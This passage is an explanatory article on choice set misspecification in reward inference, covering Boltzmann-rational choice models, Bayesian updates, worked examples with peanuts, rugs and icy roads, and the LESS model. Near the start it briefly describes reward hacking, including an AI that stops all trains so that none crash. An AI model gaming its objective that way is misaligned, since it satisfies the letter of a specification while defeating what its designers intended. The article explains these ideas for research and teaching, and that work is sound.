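# Choice set misspecification in reward inference: learning preferences when the options a person had are wrongly modelled

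## What is a choice set, and how are rewards inferred from choices?

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do. The estimate is a reward function, which assigns each outcome or course of action a number for how good it is for that person. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace two lines of work on this problem. Economists have estimated preferences from observed choices since Daniel McFadden's 1973 work, and machine-learning researchers took up much the same task in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning.

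A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the other options the person had. Someone who buys the last loaf in the shop, for example, reveals very little about their taste in bread. The choice set is the set of options the person was actually choosing from. A machine observing the person often cannot observe this set, so it has to assume one, and the assumption can be wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan named this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020).

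### Why a machine would infer a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and someone has to specify the reward. This is easy for chess, where a win can earn 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Rawat and Rust contrast chess with cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, two household jobs that have no obvious reward formula.

People can still write a formula, but it tends to leave something out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the usual result, reward hacking, in which a program optimises the objective exactly as written and so reveals how it differs from what the designers meant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Michael Wooldridge's example of an AI that is asked for a rail network on which trains do not crash and responds by stopping all the trains.

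*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) includes a case study in which a robot arm has to trade off efficient motion against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer can find weights on these three quantities that give good motions in two training environments. Many other weightings fit the same motions, but some of them bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two new environments.

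The alternative is to let people show what they want. In a demonstration, a person performs the task or guides the robot through it, and the machine records a trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the trajectory. The machine could simply copy the trajectory, but a reward function can also guide it in situations that no demonstration covered. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and reported that route recommendations improved by 16 to 24 per cent on their measure of quality.

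The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so demonstrations alone may not single one out. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. This ambiguity exists even when the machine models the person's options correctly.

### Choice set, grounding function, likelihood

Besides giving demonstrations, people provide evidence when they compare two robot motions, push a robot arm aside, or switch the robot off. Jeon and colleagues proposed that a machine can interpret all of these as reward-rational choices, in which the person picks one option from a set, approximately maximising reward. To apply this to a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify two things.

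Inferring rewards from choices uses a choice set $C$, which contains the options the person had, and a grounding function $\psi$. The grounding function is needed because a reward function scores trajectories, while people often respond with something else, such as pressing a button or saying "Do not go over the water". It maps each option $c$ in $C$ to the robot trajectory $\psi(c)$ that the option stands for, and the reward function $r$ then gives that trajectory a number, $r(\psi(c))$. When an option stands for a range of trajectories, as an instruction in words does, the average reward over that range is used instead.

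The probability that the person picks option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c')))}$$

Here $\exp$ is the exponential function, $c'$ runs over every option in the set, including the chosen one, and $\beta$ (beta) is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. This is the Boltzmann-rational model, which economists call the multinomial logit. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows towards infinity, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1. A negative $\beta$ would describe someone who tends to pick worse options. If two options have rewards that differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88 per cent at $\beta = 2$ and 99 per cent at $\beta = 5$.

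Researchers mostly fix $\beta$ in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns language models trained on human judgements, describes a fixed $\beta$ for overall noisiness as the standard approach. *MAVRL* (2026) sets $\beta$ to 5 when simulating people's comparisons of short stretches of robot behaviour.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the only information available is that the person's reward falls short of the best available by $\varepsilon$ on average. The Boltzmann distribution is the distribution over choices that adds no further assumption (technically, the one with maximum entropy), and a larger $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

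Economists derive the same formula differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that the person always takes the best option, but the observer can't see part of what makes it best, so the choice only looks random from outside. Neither explanation accounts for options the person never noticed. The formula gives every option in $C$ some chance of selection, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, but a person has no chance of picking an option they haven't noticed, however good it is.

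According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026), the formula's central assumption is that the relative preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. This is reasonable when the options are really distinct, but it fails for near-duplicates. Suppose a shopper likes peanuts and walnuts equally, so that each has a probability of one half. Listing the same peanuts twice raises the probability of peanuts to two thirds, though the shopper has no new reason to want them. A modeller therefore has to decide which options count as different, as well as which ones belong in the choice set.

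### From a choice back to a reward

The formula runs from a reward function to a choice. Inference runs the other way, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c, C) \propto P(c \mid r, C) \, P(r)$$

$P(r)$ is the prior, the probability the machine assigns to reward function $r$ before observing the choice. $P(r \mid c, C)$ is the posterior, the probability it assigns afterwards. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the machine computes the right-hand side for every candidate reward function and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are several observations, each with its own choice set, the machine multiplies their likelihoods together, which assumes that the observations are independent given the reward function.

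The options the person rejected appear in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. A candidate reward function becomes more probable when it rates the chosen option well above the rest of $C$, and less probable when it rates some rejected option higher. In the limit of a perfectly reliable person, the rule becomes the constraint that $r(\psi(c)) \geq r(\psi(c'))$ for every $c'$ in $C$. Each option in the set then rules out some reward functions, unless the other options have already ruled them out.

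Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. A person is shown two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the path around. The machine can conclude that the rug is bad to walk on, but it learns nothing about the goal, since both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates a path around the rug, the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal, so the machine can also conclude that reaching the goal is good. The person may have favoured the same path in both cases, and the extra conclusion comes entirely from the alternatives the machine counts as rejected.

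### Explicit and implicit choice sets

The table gives the choice set and the grounding for five kinds of feedback, following Jeon and colleagues. A set is explicit if the person sees the options, and implicit if the machine has to assume them.

| Feedback | Choice set | Trajectory each option stands for | Explicit or implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself | Explicit |
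| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself | Implicit |
| Correction (pushing the robot) | Every change to the robot's position the person could have made | The robot's planned path, smoothly bent through the new position | Implicit |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Press: the path so far, then standing still. Do nothing: the full planned path | Implicit |
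| Proxy reward (a designer's written attempt at the reward) | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in the training environment under that reward | Implicit |

Pressing a robot's off switch doesn't describe what went wrong, but it still gives some information about the reward. The person could have done nothing, so the machine can treat the press as evidence that they preferred the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. The proxy reward works similarly. The machine treats the designer's formula as evidence about the intended reward, because the designer preferred the resulting behaviour in training to what other formulas would have produced there.

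Implicit sets make most of this possible, because no one could list every path across a room and ask a person to rank them. They are also the weak point. In the paper that introduced the framework, Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that since nobody observes an implicit set, "we may get it wrong", which could make reward inference worse. They also warn in their closing remarks that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

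There is no agreed list of implicit choice sets, so the assumed set is a modelling decision. For a correction, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be all the shifts in position the person could have applied. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which builds on their framework, lets the person change the robot's trajectory into any other trajectory. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same framework but allow only two options, the corrected trajectory and the original. (Jeon and colleagues also have a two-option version, which they treat as a separate kind of feedback called improvement.) None of these is obviously the right description of a person shoving a robot arm, and different sets can lead to different rewards from the same shove. Models of demonstrations vary too. Larian and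 colleagues model a demonstrator who chooses one action at a time, while Jeon and colleagues model one who chooses a whole trajectory at once.

### A worked example: two packs of peanuts

Freedman and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a supermarket that stocks two packs of peanuts. One has flashy packaging and a high price, while the other is dull and cheap and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot watching the purchase assumes that the shopper saw both packs, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

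Some made-up numbers show how large the error can be. Let the robot consider two hypotheses about the shopper. Under "likes flash", F has reward 1 and D has reward 0. Under "likes value", F has reward 0 and D has reward 1. The robot starts with even odds and uses $\beta = 2$. If the choice set is {F, D}, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of buying F under each hypothesis:

$$P(F \mid \text{likes flash}, \{F, D\}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88$$

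$$P(F \mid \text{likes value}, \{F, D\}) = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{2}} = \frac{1}{8.39} \approx 0.12$$

Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{likes flash} \mid F, \{F, D\}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$$

If the robot knows the choice set was just {F}, each denominator in the same calculation has only one term, which equals the numerator. The purchase therefore has probability 1 under either hypothesis, and the posterior stays at 0.50. This is correct, because buying the only pack they saw doesn't reveal whether the person prefers flash or value.

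If this shopper likes value, the probability the first robot assigns to the truth has fallen from 50 per cent to 12 per cent because of a purchase that carried no information. A higher $\beta$ makes the error worse, because the more reliable the robot takes the shopper to be, the more strongly it treats the supposed rejection of D as evidence. With $\beta = 5$, it would put more than 99 per cent on "likes flash". The shopper made no mistake, given the options they were aware of. Further purchases of the same pack compound the robot's error.

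Freedman and colleagues write the true choice set as $C_H$ (H for human) and the assumed choice set as $C_R$ (R for robot). Here $C_H$ is {F} and $C_R$ is {F, D}, so D is an added option, which the robot wrongly assumes the shopper considered. The opposite error is an omitted option, which the person considered and rejected but the robot leaves out of $C_R$. These errors vary a good deal in how harmful they are, and Freedman and colleagues sort them into five classes.

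$C_R$ is the robot's guess about the person's options. The subscript could be misread as referring to the actions open to the robot, but Freedman and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two sets. A shopping robot might be able to read every label on the shelf and lift either pack. Those abilities matter when the robot does the shopping, but when it interprets the shopper's purchase, D belongs in $C_R$ only if the shopper had D in view. Similarly, a robot on wheels that watches someone take the lift should count the stairs among that person's options if the person knew of them and could climb them, even though the robot can't.

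## Why do machines assume the wrong options?

The stairs belong in $C_R$ only if the person can climb them, has seen them and has thought of them. A machine that watches someone take the lift observes none of this. Some errors therefore arise because people often have fewer real options than the scene suggests, and others because designers tend to pick a set that is easy to compute.

### Options that the body or the controls rule out

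Suppose someone steers a robot arm towards a cup with a joystick that moves the arm along only two axes at a time. The motors could take the arm to the cup in one smooth curve, but the person has to move it across the table first and then lower it. If the machine assumes that the person could have chosen any path the motors can produce, it will look for a reward function that favours paths with a corner. It may conclude, for example, that the person wants the arm to stay high until the last moment. Most evidence that controls restrict people in this way comes from studies of joysticks and remotely operated robots.

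Conversely, Freedman and colleagues note that the person may be more versatile than the robot assumes, so the robot leaves out options the person had.

### Options the person does not notice

The unnoticed pack of peanuts is an invented example, but economists have measured similar inattention in real shoppers. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of inattention that a computer can fit to behaviour. It applies the model to driving, where people have to attend to some objects and ignore others.

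In their model, a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains some of the objects on it and leaves out the rest. Call the objects in the picture $O$. The probability that a driver in situation $s$ forms this picture is

$$P(O \mid s) \propto \exp\big(V(s, \pi_O) - |O| + H_\lambda(s, O)\big)$$

Here $\pi_O$ is the plan that would be best if the objects in $O$ were the only ones on the road, and $V(s, \pi_O)$ is the reward that this plan earns on the real road, with everything else present. $|O|$ is the number of objects the driver keeps in mind, each of which lowers the total by 1. $H_\lambda$ is a bias towards or away from certain kinds of object. For example, someone who mostly drives in southern California may have learned to ignore ice. A driver without this bias tends to leave out things that make little difference to the trip, but the bias may lead a driver to leave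 out something dangerous.

Banerjee and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world. The driver earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but it makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. In one layout with two patches of ice, the best plan avoids both. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses the first patch, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

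They then checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain such a driver's behaviour. In another layout, they generated 100 trips by a driver with the moderate bias and fitted a reward function to them. They gave the program the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the cars, so it only had to fit an extra reward for driving on ice, the driver's randomness and how much the driver discounts the future. The best-fitting model still behaved differently. The original driver used two icy gaps between the cones about equally often, while the fitted one used the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

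Banerjee and colleagues simulated the driver and used a single layout, which they had looked for to show that the failure can happen. They also allowed only a narrow family of extra rewards, so a more flexible reward function might have matched the trips better by including a liking for particular patches of ice.

If the program is given the rewards, it can infer the driver's attention from their driving. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues recovered the biases about ice and cones well. They did worse with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to them almost regardless of bias. The method also worked on 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, using about 12 minutes of driving per driver. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet shown that it recovers the attention of human drivers, and it doesn't estimate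 attention and rewards together.

### Options the person believes are closed

A traveller who wrongly thinks the last bus has gone will walk home. A machine that has the timetable will count the bus as an option the traveller rejected, and may conclude that they enjoy walking or want to save the fare. The traveller knows about buses and may have considered taking one, so inattention doesn't explain the choice.

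People can have a narrow sense of what is possible, especially when they are in a hurry. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, studied which possibilities people recognise by default. According to TheScienceBreaker's summary for general readers, *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, participants who had to answer quickly judged immoral solutions to a problem to be impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, even though the solutions were possible in the ordinary sense.

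This experiment measured judgements about what is possible, and a person facing the problem for real might think harder. Still, it suggests that when someone doesn't do something immoral, a machine shouldn't always assume they weighed it against their other options. Suppose a traveller with no money walks home and never considers slipping onto the bus without paying. A machine that includes fare-dodging in the choice set would conclude that the traveller compared it with a long walk and found it worse. The machine may be right that the traveller disapproves of fare-dodging, but it has no basis for estimating how many miles of walking that disapproval is worth.

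### Options that never come to mind

People could cook thousands of dishes for dinner, but only a few come to mind on any evening. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and found that, by default, people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. A generally valuable action can still be a bad idea today. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, used this difference between general and current value in nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States.

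In the first experiment, participants were told to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the situation. The analysis included 185 people.

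| | Rated above the midpoint | Rated below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes that came to mind: general liking | 66% | 13% |
| Dishes that came to mind: fit with the restrictions | 49% | 33% |
| Dishes people chose: fit with the restrictions | 85% | 3% |

General liking strongly influenced which dishes came to mind, while the restrictions had a weaker influence. People then chose among those dishes by the restrictions, and general liking made no clear difference to this choice. The pattern was the same in a version about cooking for a friend. In a third version, how much a person liked a dish was a better predictor of whether it came to mind than how often they ate it.

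Food preferences are hard to control, so Morris and colleagues also created preferences in the laboratory. They randomly assigned each month a value between 1 and 12 points, and people learned these values. People then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The researchers told them, correctly, that the points were irrelevant to this task, but months with more points were still somewhat more likely to come to mind. The effect was small and appeared in three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication. The researchers could not detect the effect when the months stood for losses instead of gains.

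The tendency is difficult to reverse. In another experiment, people imagined that someone had offered to cook for them, and named either the meal they would want most or the one they would want least. Liked foods came to mind during the search for a disliked one more than six times as often as disliked foods did during the search for a liked one. A similar experiment with months suggested the same tendency, but one of its two rounds of data gave no significant result, and the researchers call it preliminary.

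People have a good reason to consider only a few options. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions, a fixed budget of time, and a memory of how good each action had usually been. Evaluating every action left time to carry out only one. The agent did best by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions that had usually been good, except when past value perfectly predicted current value. In that case, it did best by acting on habit. In the experiments, people typically reported considering between 2 and 4 options. These counts rely on people's memory of their own thoughts, which may be incomplete.

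For reward inference, these results suggest that the missing options are disproportionately ones the person doesn't much like in general, including some that would have suited the occasion very well. Suppose a bland dish would have met the dentist's rules better than the one the patient chose, but the patient never thought of it. A machine that assumes the patient considered every dish will conclude that taste outweighed the rules. But the patient may have chosen entirely by the rules among the three dishes that came to mind, with taste affecting only which dishes those were.

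The error should be smaller in ordinary circumstances. An option that has usually been bad is probably bad today too, so the person would have rejected it anyway, and adding it to $C_R$ changes little. The error causes more trouble in unusual circumstances, which is also when a machine most needs to learn what the person wants.

Other features besides past value also affect what comes to mind. In later work reported by Nautilus, Mills and Phillips asked people to think of examples from categories such as zoo animals, holidays and kitchen appliances, and concluded that people search by whichever features matter for the category. Past value is one such feature for dinners, but it matters less for zoo animals. A designer who wanted to predict the missing options would therefore need a different model for each kind of task.

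### Sets that designers choose for convenience

Designers seldom attempt such a prediction. In a simulator, the easiest set to define is every trajectory the physics allows, which is very different from the set of options a person generates. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that a list of everything one could do would include standing on one's head, buying seven cans of tomatoes, and buying eight cans.

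Such lists are also enormous. Freedman and colleagues' simulated robots could move in eight directions for up to 35 steps, which allows up to $8^{35}$, or about $4 \times 10^{31}$, sequences of moves. The researchers therefore kept only the demonstrations that were optimal under at least one of the reward functions the robot was considering. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, but the shortened list can still include options that no person would think of.

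One experiment in the paper shows this happening. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the place where a task ends. The robot treated the goal as just one feature of the environment, so its assumed set also contained a route that avoided all the lava and never reached the goal. The person's best route was long and crossed some lava. The robot inferred that the person had considered the lava-free route and preferred this one, which gave it a badly wrong estimate of the reward. Because of that one added route, the robot earned 0.666 less true reward than it would have with the correct choice set.

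When a choice set is too large to sum over, a program can replace the sum in the Boltzmann formula with a sum over a random sample of trajectories. If the program divides each sampled trajectory's term by the probability of drawing that trajectory, the average of the results approaches the true sum as the sample grows. If the sample is small and the program doesn't correct for how it was drawn, the sample effectively becomes the assumed choice set. Random trajectories mostly wander, so the sample tends to leave out the good options.

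Suppose that the robot watches someone walk around a rug, with $\beta = 2$. The path around the rug has reward 0.5 whether or not the person dislikes the rug. The path over it has reward −1 if they dislike the rug, and 1 if they don't mind it, because it is shorter. With both paths in the set, the person goes around with probability 0.95 if they dislike the rug and 0.27 if they don't mind it. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 78 per cent confident that they dislike the rug. If the sample omits the path over the rug and contains only the path around it and aimless wandering with a very low reward, the person goes around with probability close to 1 in either case, so the robot stays at about 50 per cent.

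A larger sample would fix this, but it would only approximate the designer's specified set more closely. If the person never considered crossing the rug, more computation makes the robot more precise about a comparison the person never made.

For a proxy reward, the options are the formulas a designer might have written. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this interpretation in 2017 as inverse reward design. It treats a formula as good evidence of what the designer wants in the situations where they tested it, and weak evidence elsewhere. If a cleaning robot never encountered a carpet, formulas with and without a penalty for wetting carpets would have produced the same behaviour in training. The robot should then remain unsure whether wetting carpets is bad, and can act cautiously around them.

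This caution depends on the assumed set of formulas. Suppose there were carpets in training, but the designer's software had no way to refer to them. A machine that assumes the designer could have written a carpet penalty will take its absence as a sign that wet carpets are acceptable. Designers also test only a few formulas. If a designer tested five and kept the best, the choice shows that this formula beat the other four. A machine that assumes the designer chose from 1,000 will treat the choice as evidence about 995 formulas whose behaviour the designer never saw.

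A machine can also learn from the state in which it finds a room, as Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019. The person has already been acting there for $T$ time steps. The choice set contains every state the person could have produced in that time, and the grounding function maps each state to the trajectories that could have led to it. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that someone took care to walk around it.

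Any guess about $T$ is therefore also a guess about the choice set. If a robot finds a dusty shelf and assumes that the owner has had a year to clean it, it will infer that the owner doesn't mind dust. But if the owner moved in yesterday, or the shelf is too high for them, a clean shelf may not have been one of their options.

Both methods came before the work on choice set misspecification and before the framework of Jeon and colleagues, which covers them. Freedman and colleagues used only demonstrations in their experiments and left the other kinds of feedback to future work.

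### Missing options, noise and false beliefs

The rationality parameter $\beta$ allows for mistakes, but it can't in general account for options the person didn't notice. As long as $\beta$ isn't negative, the Boltzmann formula never makes a worse option more probable than a better one. Under this formula, a shopper who prefers value and sees both packs of peanuts would buy the flashy one at most half the time, however careless they are, whereas a shopper who never notices the dull pack buys the flashy one every time.

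A lower $\beta$ limits the damage, but the machine then also learns less from the purchases where the shopper really did compare the packs. The erratic driving in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues results from the same problem. Their fitted model could not represent inattention, so it treated part of the driver's consistent behaviour as random.

False beliefs are closer to missing options, and sometimes the two are interchangeable. A person with a false belief chooses according to the outcome they expect from an option, which may differ from the outcome $\psi(c)$ that the machine expects. The traveller who thinks the last bus has gone expects that choosing the bus would mean standing at an empty stop and then walking home. If they rate this 3 below walking home straight away, and $\beta = 2$, they are $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, times as likely to choose it. A machine that deletes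 the bus from the choice set will therefore make almost the same predictions as one that models the false belief.

This works only if the option looks bad to the person under every reward function the machine is considering, and the belief doesn't change what the person expects from the remaining options. Both conditions hold when the person doesn't know the option exists, provided that their other plans don't depend on it.

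Other false beliefs add options to the person's set. Someone may walk to a café, find that it has closed down, and go on to another. They chose a plan to eat at the first café, which isn't in any list of feasible routes. A machine that considers only feasible routes has to explain the detour by a liking for long walks. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed such cases with a program that inferred a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and their inconsistency over time.

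A person can also be wrong about what every option does. In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine studied people who misunderstand how a system responds to its controls. They estimated how a person thought the controls worked from tasks whose goals the program already knew, then used that estimate to interpret the person's later actions. Deleting options wouldn't help here, because the person has every control available but expects the wrong result from each. Banerjee and colleagues cite 2024 theoretical work by Xu and Liu, which found that a wrong model of how the demonstrator thinks the world works can lead to systematic error in what inverse reinforcement learning recovers.

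The driver who fails to notice ice belongs with these cases, even though the cause is inattention, because the icy road is still among the driver's options. Suppose the icy road has an average reward of −1, the driver expects it to have a reward of 1, and a clear detour has a reward of 0. With $\beta = 2$, the driver takes the icy road 88 per cent of the time. A machine that knows the true outcomes but does not model the driver's belief predicts 12 per cent if it includes both roads in the choice set, 100 per cent if it leaves out the detour, and 0 per cent if it leaves out the icy road.

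The machine could still arrive at 88 per cent by assuming that the driver notices the detour on only about one trip in seven. This would fit the record of past trips equally well, but it would lead to the wrong advice about how to help. A sign warning of ice is no use to a driver who hasn't noticed the detour, because they know of no other road. If the driver hasn't noticed the ice, however, the same sign would lead them to take the detour on most trips.

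## How does one wrong option change the inferred reward?

If a machine wrongly includes a detour in a driver's options, it adds one term to the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. The size of that term depends on the reward function, so the mistake lowers the likelihood of some candidate reward functions more than others.

### One added option

Suppose a person chooses option $c$ from the true set $C_H$, while the machine assumes a set $C_R$ that contains the same options and one more, $a$. Let $r(c)$ be short for $r(\psi(c))$, and let $Z$ be the sum of $\exp(\beta \, r(c'))$ over the options in $C_H$. The two likelihoods are

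$$P(c \mid r, C_H) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{Z}, \qquad P(c \mid r, C_R) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{Z + \exp(\beta \, r(a))}$$

Dividing the second by the first leaves $Z / (Z + \exp(\beta \, r(a)))$. This is the probability, under the assumed set, that the person picks something other than $a$. Therefore

$$P(c \mid r, C_R) = P(c \mid r, C_H) \, \big(1 - P(a \mid r, C_R)\big)$$

Freedman and colleagues don't state this formula, but it follows directly from their model. Each candidate reward function loses a fraction of its likelihood equal to the probability, under that reward function, that the person would choose $a$. This is correct if the person considered $a$ and rejected it. If they never had $a$, the machine penalises a reward function for assigning probability to a choice the person could not have made.

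For two candidates $r_1$ and $r_2$, which give $a$ the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the odds are wrong by a factor of $(1 - p_1)/(1 - p_2)$. In the peanut example with $\beta = 2$, "likes flash" gives the dull pack a probability of 0.119 and "likes value" gives it 0.881. The factor is $(1 - 0.119)/(1 - 0.881)$, or about 7.4, which accounts for all of the robot's mistaken belief.

If every candidate gives $a$ the same probability, the factor is 1 and the added option does no harm. Absurd options on a designer's list, such as standing on one's head in the supermarket, are harmless because every candidate gives them a probability close to zero. But an option can do harm even if every candidate gives it the same reward. Suppose an office worker attends a compulsory training day, and the machine models attendance as voluntary. Staying away has reward 0 under both candidates, while attending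 has reward 1 if she likes training days and −1 if she doesn't. With $\beta = 2$, the probability of staying away is 0.119 if she likes them and 0.881 if she doesn't. The machine ends up with odds of 7.4 to 1 that she likes training days.

The error has no upper limit. A candidate reward function that gives $a$ probability 0.99 keeps a hundredth of its likelihood, and one that gives it 0.999 keeps a thousandth. A single added option can nearly eliminate a reward function after one observation if that function makes the option nearly certain. The direction of the error doesn't depend on what the person wants. If the shopper does like flashy packaging, the robot's mistake happens to move its estimate towards the truth.

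An omitted option $o$ works in reverse:

$$P(c \mid r, C_R) = \frac{P(c \mid r, C_H)}{1 - P(o \mid r, C_H)}$$

Here the machine does not penalise the reward functions that predicted $o$, even though the person rejected $o$. This is why the robot learned nothing about the rug when its sample left out the path over the rug.

When $C_R$ has several errors at once, the likelihood is multiplied by one minus the total probability of the added options (under $C_R$), divided by one minus the total probability of the omitted options (under $C_H$). Added and omitted options can therefore cancel out. If the person considered the 8:05 bus but $C_R$ contains the 8:10 instead, the likelihood stays the same as long as each candidate reward function assigns the two buses equal reward. The total probability of the wrong options matters more than their number, so one attractive option that the person never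 saw can distort the inferred reward more than a thousand poor ones.

### More data with the same wrong set

The factor $1 - P(a \mid r, C_R)$ doesn't depend on which real option the person picked, so the machine makes the same unwarranted adjustment after every observation.

These adjustments multiply. After one purchase of the flashy pack, the robot's odds on "likes flash" are 7.4 to 1. After two they are 55 to 1, and after five they are about 22,000 to 1. With the correct set, the odds would stay at 1 to 1. A strong prior only delays the error. A robot that starts at a million to one in favour of "likes value" will switch to favouring "likes flash" after the seventh purchase.

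A shopper who sometimes notices the dull pack gives the robot some real evidence, but it may not be enough. Suppose the shopper likes value, so that the dull pack is better by 1, and notices it on one trip in five. They buy the flashy pack whenever they miss the dull one, and on 12 per cent of the other trips, so it makes up 82 per cent of their purchases. A robot that assumes they always see both packs, and can fit any difference in reward, will conclude that the flashy pack is better by 0.77, because that difference predicts 82 per cent. Further purchases make the estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to the truth. For the robot even to put the two packs in the right order, the shopper would have to notice the dull one on more than 57 per cent of trips. (Economists deal with records like this by averaging over the sets the shopper might have considered.)

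### Rewards built from features

Many programs adjust a list of weights instead of comparing a few hypotheses. Let $\phi(c)$ list the measurable features of an option, such as its price and the quantity of peanuts, and let $\theta$ hold a weight for each feature, so that the reward is $\theta \cdot \phi(c)$. To find the weights that make the observed choice most probable, a program can repeatedly move them in the direction of the gradient:

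$$\nabla_\theta \log P(c \mid \theta, C) = \beta \Big( \phi(c) - \sum_{c' \in C} P(c' \mid \theta, C) \, \phi(c') \Big)$$

The sum is the average of the features the machine predicts for the person's choice, given its current weights and the set of options it assumes. The machine raises the weight of any feature that the actual choice has more of than this average, and lowers the weight of any feature that the choice has less of.

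A wrong set leaves $\phi(c)$ alone and changes the expectation. Let $\bar{\phi}_H$ be the average expected from the true set, and let $p$ be the probability of the added option $a$ under $C_R$. The machine now expects $(1 - p)\,\bar{\phi}_H + p\,\phi(a)$, so the gradient changes by

$$-\beta \, p \, \big(\phi(a) - \bar{\phi}_H\big)$$

Wrongly including an option $a$ that the person didn't have pushes the reward weights away from the features that distinguish $a$ from the person's real options. The push is stronger when the model assigns a higher probability to the person choosing $a$.

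In the peanut example, let the features be (flashiness, value), so the flashy pack is (1, 0) and the dull one is (0, 1). A robot that starts with both weights at zero and assumes both packs were in view expects (0.5, 0.5). It observes (1, 0), so with $\beta = 2$ the gradient is (1, −1), which raises the weight on flashiness and lowers the weight on value. With the correct set, which contains only the flashy pack, the robot expects the (1, 0) it observes, so the gradient is zero.

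### Options that are nearly the same

The sum in the denominator can also lead a machine to infer the wrong reward when every option in it is real. A second copy of an option adds a term to the sum, as with the peanuts listed twice. The problem is worse in robotics, because a robot arm's possible paths form a continuum, and almost every path has countless near-copies.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people's choices follow the formula in this respect. They showed people a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to pick a route. One group could choose a route to the left of the obstacle, an equally long one to the right, or a bad route included as an attention check, and 47.5 per cent chose left. Another group, of 37 people, also saw two more routes on the right, very similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann formula counts the similar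 routes as separate options and predicts that the share going left will fall to 23 per cent, but 41 per cent went left.

Their alternative model, called LESS, divides each path's term by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here $\xi$ is a path, and $s(\xi, \xi')$ is its similarity to another path $\xi'$, which is highest when their features match and falls as they diverge. Three near-identical paths then together get roughly the weight of one. LESS predicted that the share of people going left in the experiment would stay at 47.5 per cent. The observed 41 per cent differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. This is evidence against counting every route separately, but with only 37 people it isn't strong support for LESS in particular.

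Suppose that, in the same layout, a person prefers either the left side or the right, with the preferred side worth 1 and the other 0, and $\beta = 2$. The table gives the inferred odds that the person prefers the side they take, starting from even odds.

| Route taken | One route on each side | Three routes on the right, Boltzmann | Three routes on the right, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left route | 7.4 to 1 | 16.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
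| A route on the right | 7.4 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

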